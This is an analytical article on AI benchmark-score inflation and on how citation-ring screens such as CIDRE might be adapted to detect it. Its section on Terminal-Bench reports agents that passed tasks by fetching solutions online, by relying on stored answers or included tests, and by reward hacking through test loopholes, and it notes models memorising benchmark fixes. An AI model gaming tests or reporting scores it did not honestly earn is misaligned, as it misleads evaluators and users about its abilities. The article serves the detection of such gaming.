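# Citation-Ring and Authorship Screens as a Model for Detecting Coordinated Gaming of AI Benchmark Reports

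## Citation records, benchmark reports and what a screen can show

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of scholarly publications and the references that link them. Citation counts affect careers, journal rankings and university funding, so some authors and editors inflate them. In response, bibliometricians use screens, statistical procedures that pick out unusual records for closer inspection. Some screens are designed to find citation rings, groups that exchange citations to raise their members' counts. Others are designed to find authors who cite themselves too often, or universities whose authorship roles change suddenly. AI companies publish test scores that bring similar rewards, which raises the question of whether similar screens could pick out labs, or groups of labs and testers, that inflate those scores.

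### What a citation record holds

A citation is an entry in one publication's reference list that points to another publication. Authors make citations one at a time, and indexing companies gather them afterwards. Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science index, holds more than two billion cited references and uses them to compute the journal impact factor, the best-known score for a journal.

Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) defines a journal's 2025 impact factor as the number of citations that 2025 publications made to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years. A journal with 1,015 articles and reviews and 4,810 such citations scores 4.7, and would still score 4.7 with four fewer citations. A journal with ten articles and ten citations scores 1.0, but losing two citations would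 lower its score to 0.8. A few friendly references can therefore change a small journal's standing, while the same number would have little effect on a large one. The formula also counts a reference that pads the list the same as one that builds on earlier work.

Metrics shape the careers of millions of scientists, according to Ioannidis and Maniadis (2023) in *Quantitative research assessment*. Journals need a respectable impact factor to attract manuscripts. P2P Foundation's *Citation Cartels* reports that universities want a higher place in international rankings and the research money that may follow. This source is a wiki page and not strong evidence, but the motive is hardly in dispute. Goodhart's law describes the result: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, analysed more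 than 120 million papers and concluded that the law now holds for publication counts and impact factors.

### Who writes a benchmark report

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores.

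The harness is the software, tools, prompts, time limits and computing settings under which a model takes a test. Readers new to the field tend to underrate its effect on the score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta, has published MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8. The model and the benchmark were nominally the same, but the harnesses differed, so a gap of almost fifteen points can arise without cheating.

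A different party can do each of the four jobs behind a benchmark result: building the test, running it, scoring the answers and publishing the result. Academic groups and companies build many benchmarks, and independent evaluators run some of them. Epoch AI, a research group, runs some benchmarks itself and collects other results from leaderboards and primary sources. But often a lab runs someone else's test on its own model in its own harness, scores the output and publishes the number in its launch post.

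*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 100,000 public results and found that 98.2% of 49,865 model–benchmark pairs had scores from only one party, usually not the developer. The share reported by the developer alone was 15.1% for agentic benchmarks, where a model carries out tasks over many steps, and 12.5% for general ones, but only 0.8% for safety benchmarks. These shares probably understate developers' influence on what the public hears, because the count gives an obscure model on a large leaderboard the same weight as a flagship model's headline score.

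Labs have reasons to want that headline number. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, list praise, downloads, citations and the trust of institutions among the winner's rewards. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critical studies for the European Commission, add customers and investors. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI. Scores have affected funding for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts that the first US defence benchmark for speech recognition, in 1987, showed AI systems doing no better than simple statistical methods, and that this result helped cause a long shortage of funding.

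### Four explanations for one high score

Suppose a lab reports that its new model solves 80% of the tasks in a coding benchmark, and an outside group runs the same model on the same tasks and gets 72%. The eight-point gap could have arisen in at least four ways.

The discrepancy may come from an error, and not necessarily the lab's. Epoch AI warns in *Why benchmarking is hard* that every stage of running a benchmark can introduce bugs. Computing limits alone can cause errors. Engineers at Anthropic describe how a momentary spike in memory use can kill a run when the test environment has no spare memory, so that the model fails a task it would otherwise have completed. In the invented example, the outsiders' 72% could be the faulty number.

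Or the lab may have made a self-interested choice within the rules, which leave a lot open. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI for some time used a subset of 477 tasks while Anthropic ran the full set. Anthropic also changed its method between releases. It averaged over 5 trials for one model, 25 for the next and then 5 again, and it switched on the model's reasoning along the way. Each setup may have had a good technical reason. But a lab could also pick the setup that gives its model a better score, or try several private versions on a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena and release the best, without breaking any stated rule.

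A developer can game a benchmark without outside help, and does so once it knowingly publishes a number that misrepresents the model. The clearest admitted case is Meta's Llama 4, released in 2025. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview quoted by Branford and Kraft that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

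Coordinated gaming is inflation that depends on an understanding between two or more parties, such as a lab and the organisation that writes the test. Public evidence of it is thinner. Branford and Kraft point to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from experts. OpenAI paid for the work, and the two organisations agreed to keep the partnership quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model and the model's FrontierMath score. OpenAI agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. The undisclosed relationship created an opportunity for coordinated gaming, but these facts do not establish that o3's score was inflated.

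The eight-point gap would look the same in all four histories. Citation data have the same ambiguity. A mistyped journal title can misdirect a reference. Researchers in a small specialty cite one another because few other people work on the problem, and an author who builds on their own earlier work ought to cite it. Ioannidis and Maniadis call leaving out such self-citations potentially unethical, since the omission can make old work look new. Science Integrity Digest's *Citation statistics and citation rings* (2022) quotes Iztok Fister Jr., who has studied citation cartels, as seeing "a very thin line" between related researchers who cite each other and a cartel.

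### How a screen works

The general method is clearest in competition law, where authorities use it to look for price-fixing. Competition Policy International's *Why Screening Is a “Must Have” Tool for Effective* (2019) describes screens as a search for patterns that would be highly improbable if firms were really competing.

The analyst starts with a record, such as the sealed bids for a public contract, and estimates what it should look like if nobody were cheating, which statisticians call a null model. For sealed bids, in the null model, each firm works out its own price from its own costs. The analyst then measures how far the actual record departs from the null model and sets a threshold beyond which a departure counts as unusual. Each case beyond the threshold is a flag, which a person has to investigate. The OECD (2013) gives an extreme example from the United States in the 1950s,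 in which seven suppliers of electrical equipment submitted sealed bids of exactly $198,438.24. The chance of that under independent bidding is practically zero.

Clarivate's screen for what it calls citation stacking looks for a donor journal whose papers cite a recipient journal unusually often, with the references concentrated in the two years that count towards the impact factor. Clarivate compares journals with others in the same subject category because citation habits differ between disciplines. A journal beyond the threshold loses its impact factor for a year. Its publisher can appeal with data, and Clarivate reports its findings "without accusations of wrongdoing".

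In 2016 Thomson Reuters, which then published the impact factor, suspended the journal *Applied Clinical Informatics*. Its papers had supplied 39% of the 2015 citations to a sister journal, *Methods of Information in Medicine*, and 86% of those citations were to papers from the two years counted in the impact factor. In *Visualizing Citation Cartels*, on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, the publishing consultant Phil Davis traced much of the citation to four papers by two editors who each sat on both journals' boards. The papers surveyed the journals' recent articles and cited each one. The publisher called the effect unintentional and lost its appeal, and the editors apologised. Davis thought they should have known better but granted that the citation pattern could not establish what they had intended.

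The OECD notes that cartel screens usually cannot distinguish firms that agreed on a price from firms that merely watched and matched each other. This is the most awkward limit for screening benchmark reports. By analogy, three labs that adopt the same flattering test setting because a rival did so first would look much like three labs that agreed on it. A screen can also flag innocent cases and miss guilty ones, and the share of flags that inspection confirms depends partly on how common gaming is.

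Cartel screens have a mixed record. The US Department of Justice told the OECD that the methods it tried had not produced solid leads, and that it had no plans to assign more investigators to screening. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) reports that Brazil's competition authority opened its first investigation based on its screening tool, Cérebro, in 2018. Cérebro draws on large databases of public tenders, and the OECD regards poor or missing data as one of the main obstacles to wider use of screens.

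### Records that outsiders keep

Differences in the data also weaken the comparison between citations and benchmarks. A citation screen uses a record that outsiders compile. Members of a ring can add references to the index but cannot remove anyone else's, and their entries are mixed with those of thousands of journals that have no stake in the ring. Analysts can use these other, mostly honest entries to estimate a null model.

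A benchmark report often comes from the lab it favours, and that lab decides which harness to use, how many trials to average, and which scores to leave out. The OECD's 2013 paper notes that an authority can go wrong by relying on data that the conspirators published. That could be the normal situation for some of the most publicised AI benchmark scores. It is unclear how much of a method built for citation indexes still works when the suspects write part of the record.

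No published study appears to have run a citation-ring screen on AI benchmark reports. Ring detection is an active field, but the work concerns scholarly papers. Examples include CIDRE, an algorithm that searches for groups of journals that exchange too many citations, and the newer *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs* (2026).

The closest AI methods examine models one at a time or in bulk. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tests for gaming by estimating models' general ability twice, once from nine benchmarks that labs are thought to optimise for and once from ten that they are not. If labs were tuning models to the popular tests, the first estimate should be higher. Researchers at Epoch AI checked more directly for inflated scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by comparing labs' self-reported scores with the results of Epoch's own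 runs of the same models. They found no statistically significant difference for any of the top models they tested. This is some reassurance, but the comparison covers one benchmark and a selected group of models, and it would miss any inflation smaller than the statistical noise in the re-run. Neither method uses information about who paid for a benchmark, who had early access to it or who ran it, so neither can distinguish a score that a lab inflated alone from one that it inflated with a test-maker's help.

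## How AI benchmark results are inflated and what traces remain

A statistical screen needs public data, and the ways of inflating a benchmark score differ widely in how much evidence they leave. Some leave public records that anyone can find online, while others leave only a score that looks like any other. They also differ in whether a lab needs help from anyone else, which is important for a screen meant to find rings.

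### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, has no fixed questions. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site converts these battles into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank players in games and sports. Each AI model *i* has a strength π*ᵢ*, and the probability that it beats model *j* is π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). The site can therefore compare models that have not been paired, provided they share opponents. The method assumes that a model's recorded battles are a fair sample of its performance.

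Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of about two million battles that covered 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the records came from public releases, but the researchers also collected 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about their own identity. That sample revealed models that labs were testing under code names before release. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it launched Llama 4, and 43 counting the separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10, the startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none.

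Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed Cohere's model to users unusually rarely. This is a conflict of interest, but when the leaderboard's operators replied to the study, they did not dispute the count of 27.

A provider could withdraw a private variant, and outsiders would never see its score. That permits a best-of-N strategy, in which the provider tests N variants and publishes only the winner. The winner's score is too high on average even if every variant is equally good, because the selection favours lucky measurements. Suppose each measured score equals the same true level μ plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The expected best score is then

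E[best of N] = μ + σ · e(N),

where e(N) is the expected largest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for fifty. The best of 27 equally good variants should therefore score about 2.0 standard deviations above their true level. Most of the gain comes from the first few variants, so a limit of ten would remove less of the advantage than one might hope.

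An experiment by Singh and colleagues gives a rough idea of σ. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about 21 points either way, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are 95% intervals, σ is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score a little over 20 points too high. Two deliberately different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and a developer ought to pick the better version. Meta's 27 variants presumably differed too. Their scores are not public, so the number of variants does not establish how much Meta gained.

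The paper's simulated gains are less useful. Its summary of the simulation gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for twenty. Under the formula above, these figures imply standard deviations between variants of about 65 and 27 points, respectively, so they cannot both describe the same simulation.

### The operators' reply

Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, objected that the simulation's spread was an arbitrary choice, and this seems right. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would fit a σ of about five points, and more votes do shrink the error. Arena also pointed out that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a best-of-N strategy exploits ordinary noise by selecting the highest score.

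Arena's better argument is that the inflation fades after release, because new users keep voting and their votes are not subject to the selection that picked the winner. If the score pools all votes equally, the inflation shrinks in proportion to the share of votes cast before release. In an invented example, a model enters the leaderboard 21 points too high on 1,000 pre-release votes. After 2,000 new votes, the inflation is down to about 7 points. However, the bias is largest at launch, when journalists and customers are looking.

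The two sides also disagreed about who knew the rules. Singh and colleagues called private testing an undisclosed policy for preferred providers. Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any provider could use it, and that it had tested nine pre-release models for Cohere in 2025. But Arena also promised in that reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests the earlier wording was unclear about this. The programmer Simon Willison thought Arena's first public response had missed the main point. In Willison (2025), *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, he asked for a footnote on each top model saying how many variants its maker had tried and what the other variants had scored.

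Arena has since changed its rules. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of April 30, Arena marks the score of an anonymously tested model as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive after release. Arena had at first planned such a label only for providers that tested more than ten models in parallel, with a threshold of 2,000 fresh votes. The newer rule covers more models but does not specify how many votes are enough. A provider that wants an early listing must confirm in writing that it will release the tested model, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs. The current version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. It still allows multiple private variants and does not require anyone to publish their number.

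### Unequal access to the leaderboard's data

Private variants also bring a developer more user data, because each battle sends it a real user's prompt. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of all the data on the site and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) together received 29.7%. The site also showed models from Google and OpenAI far more often than some others, in up to 34% of battles on their busiest days, against 3.3% for Reka's.

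Arena said the paper gave open models only 8.8% of the leaderboard, when the true figure by Arena's count was 40.9%. But the paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena attributed the uneven display of models to a deliberate policy of showing users the best ones more often.

Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a mid-sized model with different amounts of Arena data to estimate how much the data helps. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, using another AI model as judge. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the version with 30% won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%. The Arena data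 apparently taught the models to score better with one kind of judge without improving their general knowledge.

Arena replied that ArenaHard, a fixed test with an AI judge, is not Chatbot Arena. The researchers defend the test on the grounds that its results correlate at 98.6% with Arena rankings. But a correlation across ordinary models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Arena prompts would gain as much with human voters. The doubling therefore suggests that the advantage is real, but it isn't a reliable measure of its size.

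Private testing requires the leaderboard operator's cooperation, but a rule that lets every lab test privately is not an agreement to inflate one lab's score. A lab that runs a benchmark in-house can use the same strategy alone, without leaving even code names as a trace. Singh and colleagues suggest looking at how quickly the top-ranked model changes. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took first place the next day. These changes are consistent with parallel testing of many variants, but also with two companies updating their products often.

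### Llama 4 and the version nobody could download

The model Meta entered in Chatbot Arena in April 2025, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second but was not the version Meta had released. Skila AI, a minor news site, puts the downloadable version at 32nd, and AINews reports that older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat it. Meta said it had optimised the experimental version for conversation, which Arena's voters reward.

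heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules at the time did not forbid customised models. The word "Experimental" was publicly visible, but Meta did not explain that the results would not carry over to the public model. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer". Arena released more than 2,000 of the battles for inspection and added the public version to the leaderboard.

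Meta was also rumoured to have trained Llama 4 on test questions. According to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, called this "simply not true". Yann LeCun's later admission concerned the choice of model version, not the training data, so it does not contradict him. LeCun made it in a Financial Times interview, reported in January 2026, as he was leaving to found a startup, and he was not on friendly terms with Meta's new management. Still, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he described Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, as "really upset", which suggests that Zuckerberg did not see the matter as a harmless technicality.

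Public evidence suggests that Meta acted alone, and the leaderboard's operators objected once the difference between the versions became known. People discovered it quickly because Meta had published the model's parameters, so anyone could run the released version. A lab with a closed model could switch versions between benchmarks with less risk of being caught. Outsiders might notice that its public service scored lower than the results reported at launch, but they would have trouble telling whether a different model or a different setup caused the gap.

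### Choosing what to report

A lab can also mislead while publishing only accurate scores, by leaving out the tests on which its model did badly. *SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed releases by six large labs over the year to October 21, 2026 and found 39 that reported results on public coding benchmarks. Together, those releases used 26 different benchmarks. If two equally good models were tested on all 26 and their results differed only by chance, each would lead on about 13, and each lab could usually fill a ten-row table with only wins.

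The public trace is a missing score in the results table, which can also have an innocent explanation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported scores for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The best models scored so close to full marks that these tests barely distinguished them. But the study notes that developers may also omit a benchmark because of cost or for strategic reasons, and outsiders often cannot tell which reason applies.

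Some reporting gaps are too common to serve as a warning about any one lab. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) audited 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that 35% reported no multilingual benchmark. In the table of models against multilingual tests, 93% of the cells were empty. A more useful screen would look for changes in what a lab reports, such as a benchmark that it included for three models in a row and then dropped without comment. This would still produce false alarms when a lab dropped a test because it was out of date.

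Labs can avoid gaps by making their own tests. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, gives the example of GPT-5.5, for which OpenAI reported a launch score of 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)". OpenAI did not describe how it had built or checked the test, and it gave no scores for other companies' models, so outsiders have nothing to compare the result with.

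### Training on the test

Contamination means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data, or that the model could access them during the test. It can be deliberate or accidental, and a high score doesn't show which. The most thoroughly documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 as a cleaned-up selection of 500 real software problems. A model receives a description of a bug and the code as it stood at the time, and must produce a change that passes hidden tests.

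OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, and the more ordinary one is bad tests. OpenAI chose 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. For example, some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions that used a different name.

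The other reason was memorisation. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. If memory accounted for all 31, it added 6.2 percentage points to the model's score. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact text of some problems. The fixes had been on the public internet for years, so models could memorise them without anyone stealing or colluding.

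Flawed tests can help detect inflated scores. About 82 of the 500 problems have flaws that make them extremely hard or impossible to solve honestly, so an honest score should not go much above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. A score well above 84% would suggest that the model knew details it could not have worked out, although a model could also pass a flawed test through a lucky guess at a function name.

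OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and human engineers found 249. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, so at least 56 were on broken tasks by the lower count, and at least 105 by the higher. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too lenient, which would explain some of these passes, and memorisation might explain others. In footnotes that Ganhotra collected from their launch posts, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge evidence of memorisation on these benchmarks, next to the scores.

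Retiring a benchmark can be in a lab's interest too. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* raised the possibility that a contaminated test inflates rivals' scores, especially those of open-model makers. This is speculation about motive, and OpenAI published evidence against its own model as well as the others.

Close imitations of test questions are harder to catch than copies. Branford and Kraft describe the suspicion that developers choose training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench tasks, with an effect similar to memorisation. The Arena training experiment shows that such tailoring can raise a score substantially, yet the tailoring leaves no passage for the model to recite. For copied questions, Ganhotra cites an estimate by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of a 32% to 62.5% performance gap between the problems most and least similar to the training data on two older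 coding tests. Outsiders seldom have the training data to repeat that comparison. In the multilingual audit, 87% of releases contained no contamination analysis.

A lab can train on a public test without help, but someone has to give it access to a secret one. Funding and ownership ties between labs and benchmark makers, such as OpenAI's with the makers of FrontierMath, therefore deserve separate attention.

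### The same model under better conditions

The harness can affect scores more than any of this. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results on the same set of interactive puzzles under two harnesses. The standard harness, identical for all labs, let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other used OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other. With reasoning effort set to "none", the model still scored 96.7% with the second harness.

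ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the test, ran both versions and published both results. The higher figure is a legitimate measure of what a customer could get from the full product. The trouble began when people quoted it without its conditions. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. On that same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far higher than Sol's score. TNW admitted that its own coverage had made the mistake.

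The launch of Astra on September 3, 2026 also included scores reported without their setup. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several numbers had changed within hours. Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of false statements, was 4.2% in the early copies, 2% by 5:20 p.m., and later 4.2% again. The score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a FrontierMath test fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%.

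OpenAI said it was correcting the figures to give its best estimate of the available models' performance, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact setup. Some changes did not favour Astra, such as the gains of between one and two points for two Anthropic models on a medical benchmark. But Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the accompanying technical report gave "barely any details" of the hallucination test and omitted even the number of questions. Without that number, readers cannot judge whether the difference between 2% and 4.2% is noise.

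The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the public page gave 99.99%. In ARC Prize's results, Astra scored 98.6% at the highest reasoning effort and 99.9% at a lower setting. OpenAI stated on its page that its scores were "the maximum at any effort", so the revision may have applied that rule. Reporting the maximum over six effort settings is a form of best-of-N selection, though OpenAI disclosed it.

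Launch tables also mix results from several sources. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares four launches from the same week. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4% in Anthropic's and Google's tables but 68.3% in Meta's. On AutomationBench, Meta reported a higher score for Anthropic's model than Anthropic did, 50.3% compared with 26.9%. Labs understating their rivals' scores therefore can't explain all of these differences. Meta cautions in the notes on its Muse Spark evaluations that its tools and prompts may not suit other companies' models.

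Marie also noticed that OpenAI's table repeated a run of four scores, 55.8, 42.0, 52.3 and 37.3, from Anthropic's. OpenAI had almost certainly copied Anthropic's published figures, so the match does not suggest collusion as identical sealed bids might. Any screen for suspiciously similar scores across labs would first have to remove these copied entries.

A lab's test setup leaves a trace mainly when the lab discloses it or an outsider gets a different result. Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had. Reiter called this gaming, but allowed that OpenAI's changes to the test "could perhaps be justified". In another case, a forum user, GodelNumbering, accused Meta of giving Muse Spark 1.1 more processor cores and memory than the rules of the Terminal-Bench benchmark allow, citing the limits Meta had stated in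 its own report. A screen that penalised such disclosures would most affect the labs that explain what they did.

### Passing without solving

Terminal-Bench tests how well AI agents carry out tasks on a computer's command line. Its leaderboard accepts entries from outside companies, which combine a model with their own software. Several entries have received credit for work their agents did not do or did under easier conditions.

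OpenBlock's agent, OB-1, reached the top of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard in September 2025 with a 30-minute limit on every task, although most tasks allow only five minutes. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that OB-1 had more time than allowed on 75 tasks, the correct time on two and less on three. The organisers withdrew the score but accepted that the company had made an honest mistake. OB-1 then took first place again under the correct limits, so it had not needed the extra time to rank first.

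A later OpenBlock entry was harder to excuse because, according to Terminal-Bench, the company had stored encrypted solutions inside the agent. The organisers removed the entry, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. The organisers also removed QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, because its setup had included the tests for each task. QuantFlow called this an accident, and the organisers invited it to resubmit. A third agent, ForgeCode, had fetched a solution from the internet in several runs, and the organisers changed the score of those runs to zero.

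The organisers distinguish cheating, in which the submitter alters the test or supplies answers, from reward hacking, in which the model finds a loophole during the run. Reward hacking can occur without anyone at the company wanting it. Either could in principle raise a score to the maximum. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an analysis that found it was possible to score 100% on several major benchmarks without solving a single task. This finding concerns weaknesses in the tests, and no lab is known to have published a score obtained this way.

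The evidence of this was in the software and the step-by-step records of the runs, and would not necessarily show in the final percentage. Terminal-Bench now requires such run records for every successful attempt.

### Who acted together

None of these cases shows that two organisations agreed to inflate a score. Meta acted alone with Llama 4, as far as anyone has shown, and so did each company that Terminal-Bench penalised. OpenAI controlled the launch page for Astra, although ARC Prize openly measured one of the scores on it. The contamination of SWE-bench Verified affected at least three labs at once, but they had all taken data from the same public internet.

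Private testing on Chatbot Arena comes closest to coordination, because the operator ran the tests and gave providers the results in confidence. Singh and colleagues saw this as favouritism, while Arena described it as a service open to all. Even if Singh and colleagues are right, the evidence shows unequal treatment and doesn't establish an agreement about any particular score. In the FrontierMath case, two organisations did make an agreement, but it was to keep their partnership quiet.

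| Route | Parties needed | Public trace |
|---|---|---|
| Testing many variants and publishing the best | One lab in-house; on a leaderboard, also an operator that permits it | Code names in live battles, rapid changes of leader; nothing if the tests are in-house |
| Using different model versions for different benchmarks | One lab | Version labels, and a lower score for the public model |
| Choosing which benchmarks to report | One lab | Missing scores, dropped benchmarks, internal tests without rivals' results |
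| Training on the test or close imitations | One lab if the test is public; a source of access if it is secret | Recited answers, solutions to near-impossible tasks, worse results on unfamiliar questions; little for imitations |
| Favourable harness settings | One lab | Footnotes, edited launch pages, different scores for the same model |
| Obtaining answers without solving tasks | One submitter, or the agent by itself | Stored answers in the software, records of the runs; often nothing in the score |

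## How citation-ring screens work

A citation ring always leaves some public evidence because every padded reference has to appear in a published paper, whereas most ways of inflating a benchmark score leave little. The hard part is telling the padded references from the honest ones around them.

### Why dense citation is a poor signal

One way to look for a citation ring is to search for authors or journals that cite one another more than they cite anyone else. Iztok Fister Jr. and two colleagues published an algorithm of this kind in 2016. In an interview with Retraction Watch, a news site on retractions and research misconduct, Fister compared it to community detection, which divides a network into clusters with many internal links. He added that the algorithm's output alone was not enough to accuse anyone.

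Citation rings are hard to find by searching for dense citation, because papers within a research field also cite each other heavily. Crystallographers mostly cite other crystallographers, so the search finds crystallography long before it finds a ring inside it. Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2021), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, tried three standard community-detection methods on journals that Journal Citation Reports, Clarivate's annual ranking, had suspended for trading citations. None of the communities matched a suspended group, and at most 1.2% of a community's journals belonged to one. When the researchers set two of the methods to look for communities of about three to five journals, the size of a typical ring, the best overlap was still below 9%.

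The CIDRE algorithm (short for "citation donors and recipients") first estimates how often two journals would normally cite each other, given their fields and sizes. It then looks for groups of journals linked by citations in excess of that estimate.

### Estimating the expected citations

Kojaku and colleagues took their data from Microsoft Academic Graph, a machine-compiled database of publications, and built a separate network of 48,821 journals for each year from 2000 to 2019. In each year's network, the weight *W* of the link from journal *i* to journal *j* is the number of citations from *i*'s papers that year to papers that *j* published in the previous two years, the window used to calculate the impact factor.

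A statistical method called a degree-corrected stochastic block model then sorts the journals into blocks with similar citation patterns. The blocks roughly correspond to research fields, even though the model doesn't use field labels. Kojaku and colleagues fitted the blocks once, to all 20 years combined, but recalculated the expected citations for each year. Citation volumes grow over time, so a single expectation for the whole period would have made citation counts in recent years look excessive.

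The expected number of citations from *i* to *j* is

λ = sᵒᵘᵗ(*i*) · sⁱⁿ(*j*) · Λ / (Sᵒᵘᵗ · Sⁱⁿ),

where sᵒᵘᵗ(*i*) is the number of citations *i* makes, sⁱⁿ(*j*) is the number *j* receives, Sᵒᵘᵗ and Sⁱⁿ are the same totals for *i*'s block and *j*'s block, and Λ is the number of citations from the first block to the second.

In an invented example, journals *i* and *j* belong to the same block. Journal *i* makes 400 citations and journal *j* receives 300. The block makes 20,000 citations and receives 20,000, and 15,000 citations stay inside it. Journal *i* accounts for 2% of the block's outgoing citations and *j* for 1.5% of its incoming ones, so the expected number of citations from *i* to *j* is 15,000 × 0.02 × 0.015 = 4.5.

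Suppose *i* actually cites *j* 60 times. CIDRE treats these citations as excessive only if more than half of *i*'s citations to *j*, counting papers of any age, fall in the two-year window. The number must also be improbably high under a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent random events. With a mean of 4.5, the probability of 60 or more is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

For tiny journals, λ can be so close to zero that even one citation would look significant. CIDRE therefore raises any λ below 1 to 1, so even a single test needs at least five citations to reach the 1% level.

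Testing each journal pair separately at the 1% level would produce many false alarms by chance, because there are so many pairs. CIDRE instead uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks all *M* pairs from the smallest probability to the largest. It finds the last rank *r* at which the probability is no more than 0.01 × *r* / *M*, and treats every pair up to that rank as significant. If the null model is right, only about 1% of those pairs should be chance results.

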